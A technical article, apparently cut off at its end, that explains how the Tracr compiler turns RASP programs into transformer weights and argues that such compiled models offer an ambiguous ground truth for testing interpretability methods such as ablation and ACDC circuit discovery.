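# Ambiguity of ground truth in transformers built from a known program

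## How a program becomes a transformer, and why its answer is thought to be known

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network produces its output by working out what its internal parts do. A network gets its weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, from training on data. Nobody writes down the algorithm it ends up with, so researchers have no independent record against which to check their explanations. One way around this is to write a short program and use a compiler to turn it into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. The program then serves as an answer key for testing methods of explanation.

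Tracr, a compiler that Google DeepMind released in 2023, made this practical, and researchers were still building tests on it in late 2026. These tests need a correct answer key. A test that marks a method down for giving a different answer also needs that key to be the only correct one. How far a three-line program can meet this stronger requirement depends on how the compiler turns the code into weights.

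### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are usually words or fragments of words but are single letters in Tracr's small examples. It first gives each position a vector that encodes the token and its place in the sequence. These vectors are called the residual stream. Each layer then reads from the stream and adds its result back to it, so any later layer can use that result.

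Attention heads carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head scores every position in the sequence, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head uses these weights to average information from all the positions, then adds the result to the residual stream. If x is the matrix of all the residual vectors, the head computes the weights A = softmax(x W_QK xᵀ) and adds A x W_OV to x. W_QK determines how much weight each position gets, and W_OV determines which information the head copies and where in the vector it goes.

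An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes the vector at each position without access to the other positions. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, sets the negative entries to zero and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A wide enough layer can compute almost any function of that vector.

### RASP

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, a programming language designed around this division of labour. A RASP expression takes the input sequence and returns a sequence of the same length. The basic expressions are `tokens`, which returns the input itself, and `indices`, which returns the positions, counting from zero.

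Elementwise operations change each entry without reference to other positions, and they correspond to MLP layers. For example, `3*indices` on the word "hello" gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. Combining entries from different positions requires `select` and `aggregate`, which together correspond to an attention head. `select` compares every position with every other by some rule and returns a grid of yes and no. For each row of the grid, `aggregate` averages the values in the columns marked yes. If the three rows select the first position, no position, and the first two positions, then aggregating the values 10, 20, 30 gives 10, 0, 15.

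Weiss and colleagues used the language to work out how many heads and layers a task needs at most. They left the derivation of actual weights outside the scope of their work. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, supplied it. Their running example is a program called `frac_prevs`, which computes at each position the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. (Weiss and colleagues had written an earlier version as a helper for checking brackets, where the fraction of opening brackets minus the fraction of closing ones shows whether too many have closed.)

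```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The code marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0. For each position, it then selects that position and all earlier ones and averages their marks. Attention in this model can reach later positions as well as earlier ones, so the program itself has to exclude the later ones, which it does with `prevs`.

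### From code to weights in six steps

1. Tracr traces the program into a computational graph. For `frac_prevs` the graph has five nodes: `tokens` feeds `is_x`, `indices` feeds `prevs`, and those two feed `frac_prevs`.
2. It works out which values each node can take. With a vocabulary of two letters and three positions, `is_x` can be 0 or 1, and `frac_prevs` can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
3. It translates each operation separately into a block of weights, using templates that the developers designed by hand. Elementwise operations become MLP blocks and select-aggregate pairs become attention blocks.
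4. It assigns the blocks to layers so that every operation comes after the ones it depends on. The method is a rule of thumb, and the resulting model is sometimes larger than it need be.
5. It gives each node its own dimensions of the residual stream, which no other node uses, and stacks the blocks.
6. It writes everything out as the ordinary weight matrices of a transformer.

According to DeepMind's documentation, the Tracr compiler calculates the weights directly instead of training them by gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments by which ordinary networks learn.

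### One input, layer by layer

With a vocabulary of a, b, c and x and room for five positions, the compiled model has a residual stream of 14 named dimensions. Six record the token: one for each letter, one for padding, and one for the bos marker that opens every sequence. Five record the position, from `indices:0` to `indices:4`, and `one` holds the constant 1. These twelve hold the input. The remaining two, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, start empty and receive the results of the calculation.

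Lindner and colleagues trace the input bos, x, a, c, x through a model with two attention layers and two MLP layers. Attn 1 adds nothing. MLP 1 reads the token dimensions and writes a 1 into `is_x` wherever the token is x. Attn 2 averages the `is_x` values and writes the result into `frac_prevs`. MLP 2 adds nothing, and the `frac_prevs` dimension then holds the model's output.

| | bos | x | a | c | x |
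|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| `is_x` after MLP 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions that Attn 2 averages | – | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 |
| `frac_prevs` after Attn 2 | – | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The two idle layers result from the architecture. Tracr's transformers always begin with an attention layer, and attention and MLP layers alternate in pairs. This program needs an MLP layer before its attention head, so the compiler has to add an empty attention layer before that MLP layer and an empty MLP layer after the attention head. Anyone scoring an explanation of the model then has to decide whether a correct one should mention the empty layers.

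The bos marker handles positions that select nothing. RASP allows such empty selections, but softmax weights always add up to one, so a real head has to put its weight somewhere. Tracr sends it to the marker. The alternative, as DeepMind explains, would have been to treat an empty selection as if it selected everything. A selected position scores 1, an unselected one 0 and the marker 1/2, and the compiler multiplies all scores by 100 before the softmax. At the letter c, the positions of x, a and c each score 100 and the marker scores 50, so the marker gets less than one part in 10²¹ of the weight. The three letters share the rest equally, and the average of 1, 0 and 0 is 1/3.

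### Circuits, ablations and interchange interventions

Researchers who study trained networks usually look for a circuit, a subset of the components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour, rather than try to describe the whole network. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) treat the network as a graph. Its nodes are heads and MLP layers, and its edges are the routes between them through the residual stream. They then remove as many edges as they can without spoiling the behaviour. In `frac_prevs`, the obvious candidate circuit runs from the token embedding through MLP 1 and Attn 2 to the output, and another connection carries the positions to Attn 2.

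Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its activation (the value it produces on a given input) and checking how the model's output changes. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, gives three usual replacements: zero, the activation's mean over a dataset, and a resampled value, taken from another input. Here is what each does to MLP 1's output in the example. The mean assumes a dataset in which a, b, c and x are equally common, and the resampled value comes from the input bos, a, x, c, b.

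| Replacement | `is_x` at the four letters | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Mean | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Resampled | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 |

Each replacement changes the output, so MLP 1 belongs to the circuit whichever one is used. But the replacements are not equally natural, since the mean puts 1/4 into a dimension that otherwise holds only 0 or 1. Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling because zeros and means can push a network into states it never reaches on its own.

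Resampling also has a weakness, which shows up in `frac_prevs`. Conmy and colleagues used the program, under the name tracr-xproportion, to test ACDC, an algorithm that works backwards from the output and deletes each connection whose replacement makes less difference than a set threshold. Their reference circuit had 10 edges. Position vectors are the same for every input, so resampling them from another input puts the same numbers back, and a connection that carries only position looks useless. In this program, position alone determines which letters Attn 2 averages. The researchers therefore randomised the positions in the replacement inputs, but ACDC still did poorly with resampled values. With zeros instead, the same algorithm on the same model recovered the same reference circuit perfectly at any threshold above zero. *CircuitKIT* similarly warns that, for circuits in general, the choice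 of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods.

An interchange intervention is the same operation as resampling, but with a stricter test. The researcher runs the model on one input, sets a chosen internal variable to the value it has on another input, makes the same change in the program, and compares the two outputs. The model's output has to match the program's, whereas in an ablation it would only have to change. For example, suppose the variable is `is_x`, the input is bos, x, a, c, x, and the new value comes from bos, a, x, c, b. The last line of the program then averages the marks 0, 1, 0, 0 and returns 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. The compiled model returns the same four numbers, as the last row of the table shows.

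### The case for compiled models as ground truth

Lindner and colleagues offered Tracr as a way to test interpretability methods on models whose mechanisms are already known. They compare the usual situation in interpretability to designing a microscope lens without ever being able to try it on a familiar object. Circuits that researchers had worked out by hand in trained networks were a partial substitute, but they take a lot of work to find, and Lindner and colleagues point out that even careful analyses of them can be incomplete or wrong. In a compiled model, the mechanism is specified first and every operation has its own labelled dimensions, so a researcher can look up what MLP 1 does before testing whether a method finds it.

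One method they had in mind is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a layer's activations to test whether a feature is present there. A linear probe for "this token is an x" would succeed on `frac_prevs` from the start, before MLP 1 runs, because the dimension `tokens:x` already holds the information. Anyone who took the probe's success as a sign of where the network computes `is_x` would pick the wrong layer. This mistake is obvious in a compiled model but could easily go unnoticed in a trained one.

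They advise treating success on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique", because compiled models are simpler than trained ones and will stay so. Each variable in a compiled model has its own axis. A method could rely on this and still fail on trained networks, where features share dimensions. RASP also cannot express circuits that slightly raise or lower the probabilities of the next word, as many circuits in language models do. A method that fails on compiled models may still be sound, since it might depend on properties that only trained networks have.

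All of this caution concerns the step from compiled models to trained ones. Lindner and colleagues have no such reservation about the compiled model itself, and say Tracr lets researchers apply their methods to "models they fully understand".

*TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) collects 121 RASP programs with their compiled weights. A language model wrote many of the programs, and people then checked the code. Others have since retrained compiled models to look more like ordinary networks while keeping the program's structure, and collected them in InterpBench. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses that collection to test whether AI agents can explain circuits, with 84 circuits and 163 components. The researchers assigned each component's correct role by reading the RASP source. In their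 running example, `frac_prevs`, the MLP layer is an "indicator" and the attention head is an "aggregator". The best agents named the right role for 79% of components.

Two other studies use compiled programs for different purposes. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compares more than thirty measures of an explanation's validity across ten systems, one of which is a Tracr model. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses compiled RASP programs to study when two networks share an interpretation.

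Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, train a neural network to predict circuits, using the circuits of compiled programs as training labels. They use compiled programs because they know of no established way to get circuits that are unique or provably correct for real-world transformers. If the reference circuit is only one of several valid ones, a predictor trained on it learns patterns specific to the compiler along with whatever is general about circuits.

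Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) agree in *Sparse Transformer* that the lack of a reliable ground truth holds the field back, but object that models built around toy tasks do not process natural language. They train a small language model on children's stories and allow only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time, so that the neurons can serve as known units. Their model is more realistic than a compiled one, but it does not come with a program, because nobody wrote the algorithm that its neurons carry out.

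### Four candidates for the reference answer

To say that the program is the answer leaves open which object a test should compare a method's output with. For `frac_prevs` there are at least four:

- The program text, meaning the three lines of code with their variable names. Khan and colleagues read the roles of components from text of this kind.
- The computational graph, with its five nodes. Swapping the first two lines of the code gives a different text and the same graph.
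- The list of active components, MLP 1 and Attn 2, with or without the connections between them. `prevs` and `frac_prevs` are separate nodes in the graph, but a single attention head carries out both. The 10-edge circuit that Conmy and colleagues used belongs here, and so do the labels from which Tan and colleagues train their predictor.
- The weights. They settle the output on every input, and they also contain the factor of 100, the marker's score of 1/2 and two layers that add nothing, none of which appears in the three lines of code.

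## What the compiler decides that the program does not say

Tracr has to choose how many layers the model has and which numbers represent each value, because a programmer who writes `frac_prevs` does not specify them. One program can therefore lead to many sets of weights. Tracr also drops some of what the programmer wrote, so many programs can lead to the same weights.

### How lines of code become layers

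Tracr merges elementwise operations that directly follow one another. Suppose a programmer writes the first line of `frac_prevs` in two steps:

```
not_x = (tokens != "x")
is_x = 1 - not_x
```

The compiler combines the steps that compute `not_x` and `is_x` into a single operation from `tokens` to `is_x`, and the weights are the same as before `not_x` was added to the program. The model has no dimension for `not_x`, so anyone who used the program text as the reference answer would look for a step that the model does not perform.

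Several operations can also share a layer. Lindner and colleagues compile `pair_balance`, which computes the fraction of opening brackets so far minus the fraction of closing ones. The program uses `frac_prevs` twice, but its compiled model has no more layers than the model for `frac_prevs` alone. MLP 1 marks both kinds of bracket, Attn 2 averages both sets of marks, and MLP 2, which is unused in the `frac_prevs` model, does the subtraction.

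To place an operation, Tracr finds the longest chain of operations leading to it from the input. The length of the chain gives the operation's step. Each step normally gets its own attention layer and MLP layer. Two successive steps share a pair only if the first consists entirely of attention operations and the second entirely of elementwise ones. This rule can waste layers, as in a program with four operations:

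| Operation | Input | Smallest layout | Tracr's layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (attention) | `tokens` | Attn 1 | Attn 1 |
| M (elementwise) | `tokens` | MLP 1 | MLP 1 |
| N (elementwise) | result of A | MLP 1 | MLP 2 |
| P (attention) | results of M and N | Attn 2 | Attn 3 |

The first step contains both A and M, so Tracr does not merge it with the second, and N ends up one MLP layer later than necessary. Both layouts carry out the program correctly. The program determines only that N comes after A and that P comes last.

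### Which values, and in what form

Tracr computes a set of possible values for each variable and reserves a dimension for each value, but some of these values never occur on any input. DeepMind gives the example of a program that reverses a sequence, which contains the line `opp_index = length - indices - 1`. For a model with room for five positions, the compiler allows lengths from 0 to 5 and positions from 0 to 4. It combines every length with every position, which gives values of `opp_index` from −5 to 4. In a real input the position is always smaller than the length, so only 0 to 4 can occur, and the other five of the ten dimensions always stay at zero.

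The MLP that subtracts the position from the length works as a lookup table with an entry for each of the 30 combinations of position and length, only 15 of which can occur. Someone could overwrite the other 15 entries, and the model would still reverse every sequence correctly.

The compiler also needs a way to represent each value. A categorical (or one-hot) encoding gives each possible value its own dimension, and represents a value by putting a 1 in that value's dimension and 0 in the others. A numerical encoding uses a single dimension and stores the value there as a number. With five possible positions, numbered from 0, position 3 is 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 in the first encoding and 3 in the second.

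RASP as Weiss and colleagues defined it does not distinguish between categorical and numerical variables. Tracr adds the distinction as an annotation on each variable, with categorical as the default. Some operations require a particular encoding. `is_x` has to be numerical because `frac_prevs` averages it, and the variables that a selector compares have to be categorical. The encoding also affects how a component works. An MLP with categorical inputs and outputs looks up the answer, while one with numerical inputs and outputs divides the input into small ranges and approximates the function on each.

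A one-hot encoding can fail when a head averages values. The average of two different one-hot vectors has 1/2 in two places, which represents no value. Tracr cannot rule this out when it compiles a program, so it can produce a model that returns wrong outputs without warning. In that case, the source program does not correctly describe even the model's outputs.

### Selectors that a head cannot combine

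RASP lets a programmer combine selectors with `and`, `or` and `not`. The sorting program by Weiss and colleagues uses this to handle duplicates by selecting, for each number, all smaller numbers and any equal ones that come earlier. Tracr generally accepts only selectors that compare two variables, because an attention head computes each score from only two inputs, one from the position that selects and one from the position being considered.

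A programmer who needs `select(A, B, ==) and select(C, D, ==)` can rewrite it by hand. One new variable holds the values of A and C as a pair, another holds those of B and D, and a single selector compares the pairs. If each original variable has ten possible values, each pair has 100 possible values and needs 100 dimensions. The model also needs MLP layers to form the pairs. Lindner and colleagues decided against automating this, partly because of the size and partly because it would break the one-to-one match between selectors in the code and heads in the model.

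`and` can also be implemented with only one head and no extra MLP. Each selector scores a position 1 if it meets the selector's condition and 0 if it doesn't, and the head adds the two scores. A position that meets both conditions gets 2, any other gets at most 1, and the bos marker gets 3/2. After the softmax, nearly all the weight goes to the positions with a score of 2, or to the marker if there are none. The same line of RASP can therefore correspond to two quite different circuits.

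The trick fails for `or`. Positions that satisfy either condition should all get the same weight, but those that satisfy both score 2 and those that satisfy only one score 1. Tracr multiplies the scores by 100, so positions that satisfy both get e¹⁰⁰ times as much weight as positions that satisfy one. Lindner and colleagues prove that no other way of scoring works for typical selectors whose variables have separate dimensions. One could work only if one selector is constant, or if each selector's rule splits into a condition on the selecting position and a separate condition on the selected one.

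Their own sorting program avoids combined selectors. It adds a small multiple of the position to each number so that no two are equal, then sorts them without having to handle duplicates. This gives the same output as the program by Weiss and colleagues but uses a different algorithm. A test that uses the compiled sorting model has to take the rewritten program as its source.

### A quantity that the program never names

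`selector_width` counts how many positions a selector picks in each row. In `sort_unique`, a program that sorts numbers without duplicates, the selector `smaller` picks the numbers that are less than each number. The line `target_pos = selector_width(smaller)` counts them, which gives each number's place in the sorted sequence. A second attention head then moves each number to its place.

Attention heads compute averages, so a head cannot return a count directly. Tracr therefore gives the bos marker the same score as a selected position, 1 instead of the usual 1/2. If the selector picks w positions, the head spreads its weight evenly over those positions and the marker. The value it averages is 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else, so the result is x = 1/(1+w). An MLP then computes w = 1/x − 1 and clears what the two layers have written at the marker's position.

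For the input bos, 5, 2, 9 the steps are:

| | bos | 5 | 2 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller numbers (w) | – | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Output of Attn 1, 1/(1+w) | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| `target_pos` after MLP 1 | cleared | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Between the two layers, the model holds the fractions 1/2, 1 and 1/3, which no variable in `sort_unique` takes as values. Describing Attn 1 as producing a reciprocal is correct, but a scorer who knows only the program has nothing to compare that description with. Describing Attn 1 as counting the smaller numbers sounds closer to the code, but the count does not exist until MLP 1 has run.

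The difference also affects ablations, because replacing the head's output with its mean is not the same as replacing the program's variable with its mean. Suppose w is 0 on half the inputs and 4 on the other half, so that its mean is 2. The mean of the head's output is then (1 + 1/5)/2 = 3/5, which 1/x − 1 converts to 2/3 rather than 2.

Weiss and colleagues wrote `selector_width` in ordinary RASP, but Lindner and colleagues compiled it directly because the most efficient version uses the bos marker, which a RASP program cannot access. Compiling a plain RASP version would produce a different model from the same expression, `selector_width(smaller)`, possibly with different intermediate values.

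### Many programs, many sets of weights

Compilation removes several kinds of difference between programs. It ignores the order of independent lines and any lines that the output does not depend on. Renaming a variable changes only the labels of its dimensions and possibly their order. Different elementwise operations can also compile to the same weights, because with categorical inputs Tracr records only which output belongs to which input. If the vocabulary is a, b, c and x, the conditions "the token is x" and "the token is not a, b or c" give the same table and so the same weights. They would differ if the vocabulary also included d.

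This limits any attempt to recover the original code from the weights. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) trains a model to translate compiled weights back into RASP, using pairs of programs and weights that Tracr generated. Such a model can learn which of two equivalent conditions programmers write more often, but the weights do not show which one a particular programmer wrote.

Conversely, the weights can change in many ways while the program stays the same:

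- **Vocabulary and length.** With two letters and three positions, the compiled `frac_prevs` has 10 dimensions instead of 14.
- **Sharpness of attention.** Multiplying the attention scores by 200 instead of 100 would give different weights and practically identical outputs.
- **Splitting of matrices.** A standard transformer stores W_QK as the product of two smaller matrices, and infinitely many pairs of matrices have the same product.
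- **Choice of axes.** A researcher can rotate the residual stream and adjust every layer to match. Each variable then lies along a mixture of dimensions, but the calculation is the same. Lindner and colleagues suggest this as a simple way to make compiled models harder to read.

One compiler setting changes what a program computes. Tracr can build models with causal attention, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, as in most language models. `frac_prevs` then no longer needs its selector `prevs` to exclude later letters. But a program that finds the length of a sequence by counting all positions returns 1, 2, 3 on a three-letter input instead of 3, 3, 3.

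Compilers differ in how they structure layers. *ALTA* presents a language inspired by RASP and a compiler that can also handle loops. The compiler can produce Universal Transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly, whereas Tracr builds a fixed stack of separate layers.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* formally defines this relation. The definition assumes a fixed architecture and a set of permitted alignment maps, which specify which part of the network represents each variable. A program's implementations are all the weight settings that the program describes under at least one map. Their number depends on how detailed the description is. If it covers the network's complete computation and only one map is permitted, there is exactly one implementation. If it covers only inputs and outputs, every network with the right outputs qualifies. A RASP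 program specifies more than inputs and outputs but less than the complete computation.

The same study produced such implementations for the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. For each of six RASP programs that solve this task, the researchers made 100 networks with a training method meant to preserve the program. The networks had 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 heads and residual streams of 32 to 2,048 dimensions, and all reached at least 96% accuracy. A linear transformation could approximately turn the activations of one network into those of another made from the same program, but the components and their positions varied with the architecture.

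### Compressing a compiled model

Compiled models reserve dimensions for a variable even in layers that do not use it. Trained networks seem to use their dimensions more efficiently, and can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing them into a smaller residual stream.

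Their method uses one matrix W with D rows and d columns, where D is the original number of dimensions and d the smaller one. The model applies W to everything a layer writes to the residual stream and the transpose of W to everything a layer reads from it. All other weights stay as Tracr made them, and gradient descent adjusts only W. The quantity it minimises has two parts with equal weight:

- the error of the compressed model's output compared with that of the original;
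- the sum over all layers of (h_i(x) − ĥ_i(x))², where h_i(x) is the original output of layer i on input x, and ĥ_i(x) is the corresponding output in the compressed model.

The second part is meant to preserve the calculation as well as the result. Lindner and colleagues report that other weightings of the two parts gave similar results.

For `frac_prevs`, the residual stream could shrink from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss of performance, but below 6 the model got worse. In a version with 8 dimensions, the three most important quantities, `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, mostly kept separate directions, although `tokens:x` and `is_x` overlapped somewhat because they carry nearly the same information. The dimensions for a, b and c disappeared because the program never needs to tell these letters apart. The position dimensions survived but overlapped.

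Principal component analysis, a standard compression method, made a different selection because it keeps the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not the program needs them. In this respect, the trained compression followed the program more closely.

For `sort_unique`, by contrast, the compressed model's layers no longer produced the same outputs as the original's, even though the model sorted almost perfectly. The average cosine similarity across layers stayed at about 0.8, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Lindner and colleagues traced the discrepancy to `target_pos`. The compiled model stores it as a one-hot vector, while the compressed model seems to use a single dimension and indicate the position by the size of the number.

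### Does the compressed model still run the program?

Whether the program still describes the compressed model depends on what counts as the program. In RASP as Weiss and colleagues defined it, `target_pos` is a number for each position, and nothing in the code determines how a network should store it. If the compressed model calculates that number and uses it to move each token to its place, all four lines of `sort_unique` still describe the model, but the compiler's labels, which assign a separate dimension to each value of `target_pos`, are no longer correct.

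A similarity of 0.8 does not show which of these readings is correct. Rotating the residual stream of a compiled model would also lower the cosine similarity of its layer outputs, because the measure compares how two models store their results, but every step of the calculation would stay the same. An interchange intervention on `target_pos` would test the algorithm more directly, by showing whether the tokens move where the program would send them. Lindner and colleagues compared layer outputs and did not run this test.

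There is still some reason to suspect that the mechanism really changed. The second attention head in `sort_unique` compares `target_pos` with the positions, and Tracr's attention heads can compare only one-hot variables. If the compressed model uses a numerical encoding here, it matches positions in a way that the compiler's templates do not provide.

Lindner and colleagues conclude that compressed models may not stay faithful to the original RASP program, even when training can change only one matrix. They call this a setback for building compression into the compiler, because "the compiler's annotations no longer serve as the exact ground truth". They also see an opportunity, since such discrepancies could show how neural networks tend to represent a calculation. DeepMind's documentation describes the compression as a way to keep the computation faithful to the uncompressed program, while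 *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations* calls the compressed models largely unfaithful, citing the same cosine similarities. The published evidence is too weak to establish either description. Lindner and colleagues found the mismatch in some models and analyse one, `sort_unique`, in detail.

Using a different matrix at each layer or also retraining the other weights would have given the compression more freedom. That might have made the models more realistic, but it would also have given training more ways to depart from the source program.

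## Components that do nothing, and who decides that they do nothing

Much of the compiled `frac_prevs` model makes no difference to its output. Two of its four layers add nothing, and after MLP 1, five of the 14 dimensions hold information that no later layer reads. Penalizing an explanation for including such parts seems fair, but it requires a list of them. The source program does not contain one, and different experiments on the same weights produce different lists.

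### Idle parts of `frac_prevs`

Attn 1 and MLP 2 are idle because all their weights are zero. Attn 1 still has an attention pattern, since a softmax over equal scores spreads its weight evenly over all positions, but W_OV copies nothing. Both layers add zeros to the residual stream on every input. Zero, mean and resampled replacements all put the same zeros back, so none of them can affect the output. Any other value might. If a researcher wrote a 1 into the `frac_prevs` dimension in place of MLP 2's zero, the output would rise by 1. (Researchers who retrain compiled models cannot count on such layers staying idle, and use an extra training term, the strictness loss, to keep them so.)

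The dimension `tokens:x` carries information, but only MLP 1 uses it. Attn 2 reads `one`, `tokens:bos`, `is_x` and the position dimensions, and the output comes from `frac_prevs`. A researcher can therefore set `tokens:x` to any number after MLP 1 without changing the output, even though a probe on that dimension would still detect the letter x at every later layer. After Attn 2, `is_x` and the position dimensions can also be changed without affecting the output.

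Tracr's transformers leave out layer normalisation, as Lindner and colleagues note. Most transformers include this step, which rescales the vector at each position according to the size of all its entries, so a large number in an unread dimension would shrink the others. Without it, no value written to an unread dimension can affect the output, which makes such a dimension more idle than a layer of zeros. A flexible alignment map can use these dimensions to make a wrong program appear to fit.

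Other parts, such as the dimension `one` and the position vectors, are used but never vary between inputs. Attn 2 depends on both, yet resampling them changes nothing. Which parts are constant also depends on the test inputs. If no test input contains an x, MLP 1 always writes 0, and the output is 0 whether or not MLP 1 is present. If every test input has an x in the same places, as `bos, x, a, c, x` and `bos, x, b, b, x` do, resampling MLP 1 doesn't change the output, but zeroing it does.

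The fallback to the bos marker is never needed in `frac_prevs`, because every letter selects at least itself. But the marker still takes a tiny share of the attention, which lowers the output at the letter c in the running example by about 2 × 10⁻²³ from 1/3. An ordinary computer rounds this difference away, but the fallback would not meet a strict enough definition of "no effect".

Finally, some entries in the weights go unused because the test inputs never reach them. The selector `prevs` compiles to a table with 25 entries, one for each pair of the five positions. Four-letter inputs don't use the nine entries that involve the fifth position. Overwriting those nine would not change the result of any test on four-letter inputs, although a five-letter input could expose the change. The impossible combinations of length and position in the list-reversing program are unused in a stronger sense,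 because no valid input reaches them.

### The position pathway in numbers

The connection from the embedding to Attn 2 carries the positions, the constant 1 and the label of the bos marker. Whether the connection counts as idle depends on what a researcher replaces it with. The researcher can calculate the result by hand, using the formula that Lindner and colleagues give for the attention scores.

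Let p_i be the position vector of the letter that selects and p_j that of the position it considers. L is the 25-entry table, with a 1 wherever j ≤ i and a 0 elsewhere. The value of `one` at the selecting letter is o_i, and b_j is 1 at the bos marker and 0 elsewhere. Then:

score(i, j) = 100 × (p_iᵀ L p_j + ½ o_i b_j)

The marker has no position vector, so it scores 50. The head averages `is_x`, which arrives from MLP 1 over a separate connection and stays at 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 throughout. The table shows what different replacements do on the input bos, x, a, c, x. The last column gives the mean squared error against the normal output.

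| What Attn 2 receives from the embedding | Scores at c for bos, x, a, c, x | Output at the four letters | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The normal values | 50, 100, 100, 100, 0 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | 0 |
| Values from bos, a, x, c, b | 50, 100, 100, 100, 0 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | 0 |
| Zeros in the position dimensions | 50, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.40 |
| Zeros in all dimensions | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2/5, 2/5, 2/5, 2/5 | 0.10 |
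| The average position vector at every letter | 50, 62.5, 62.5, 62.5, 62.5 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 0.07 |
| Shuffled positions: 2, 0, 3, 1 | 50, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 2/3, 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0.10 |

Resampling has no effect, and the connection is therefore idle by this test, because any comparison input of the same length has the same positions and the same marker, whether or not it only reorders the letters.

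Putting zeros in the position dimensions leads to the opposite conclusion. All letters now score 0 and the marker still scores 50, so nearly all the attention goes to the marker, where `is_x` is 0. The fallback, which no normal input triggers, determines the whole output.

Zeroing the entire connection also removes the marker's advantage. All five positions score 0, so the head averages two marks over five positions. Cutting the connection only for the selecting letter, or only for the positions it considers, gives the same result, because each term in the score is the product of one value from each side.

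If the researcher replaces the position vectors with means, the result depends on how the means are taken. A separate average for each position gives back the normal position vectors, so nothing changes. An average over all four letters gives each letter the same vector, with 1/4 in four places, and the head averages all four letters. Ten of the 16 pairs of positions satisfy j ≤ i, so the score is 100 × 10/16 = 62.5, which is higher than the marker's 50.

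Shuffling the positions changes the output in a way the source program can account for. If the letters x, a, c, x have positions 2, 0, 3, 1, they read a, x, x, c in order of position. `frac_prevs` returns 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 on that sequence, and the model gives the same numbers to the corresponding letters. Zeroing out the position information has no counterpart in the program, because the variable `indices` always has a value.

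### How ACDC scored on two compiled programs

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on `frac_prevs` and on a compiled program that reverses a list. For both programs, they randomly paired each test input with a different test input and used that second input, with randomised positions, as the replacement input.

When researchers study a behaviour in a language model, they can choose replacement prompts that do not call for it. They cannot do this with a compiled model. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), which tests circuit discovery on four compiled programs, points out that each model's weights implement only one task, so no negative example can turn the circuit off. The replacement is always another instance of the same task, so it preserves whatever the instances have in common.

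Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two other methods. Subnetwork Probing (SP) learns by gradient descent which components to keep, and Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of their effect. The researchers varied each method's threshold and plotted the share of correct connections found against the share of wrong ones included. The score is the area under this curve, which is 1 for a perfect method.

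| Method | `frac_prevs`, resampled | `frac_prevs`, zeros | Reversal, resampled | Reversal, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| SP | 0.525 | 0.829 | 0.193 | 0.801 |
| HISP | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.577 |

The researchers joined the points of the curve pessimistically, giving a method no credit between the circuits it returned. A method that returned a single circuit with a fifth of the right connections and no wrong ones would score 0.2, so ACDC's score of 0.2 does not mean that it did worse than guessing. HISP's scores are identical for both replacements, although its formula differs between them.

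When the researchers scored whole components instead of connections, ACDC again reached 1.000 on both programs with zeros, compared with 0.750 and 0.312 with resampled values. They also ran ACDC on single neurons and single dimensions of the residual stream. At that level, it removed every part of the `frac_prevs` model that the calculation does not use, including unread dimensions inside active components.

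The low score on list reversal may occur because the test inputs all have the same length, which randomising positions would not change. The program uses the length of the list to calculate where each token should go. If the length never varies, resampling a connection that carries only the length has no effect, so the connection appears to do nothing.

In trained language models, however, resampled values worked better than zeros. On a task where GPT-2 must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, ACDC scored 0.869 with resampled values and 0.539 with zeros. Resampling also did better on two other tasks, comparing years and completing the documentation of a Python function.

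### Six choices behind one ablation

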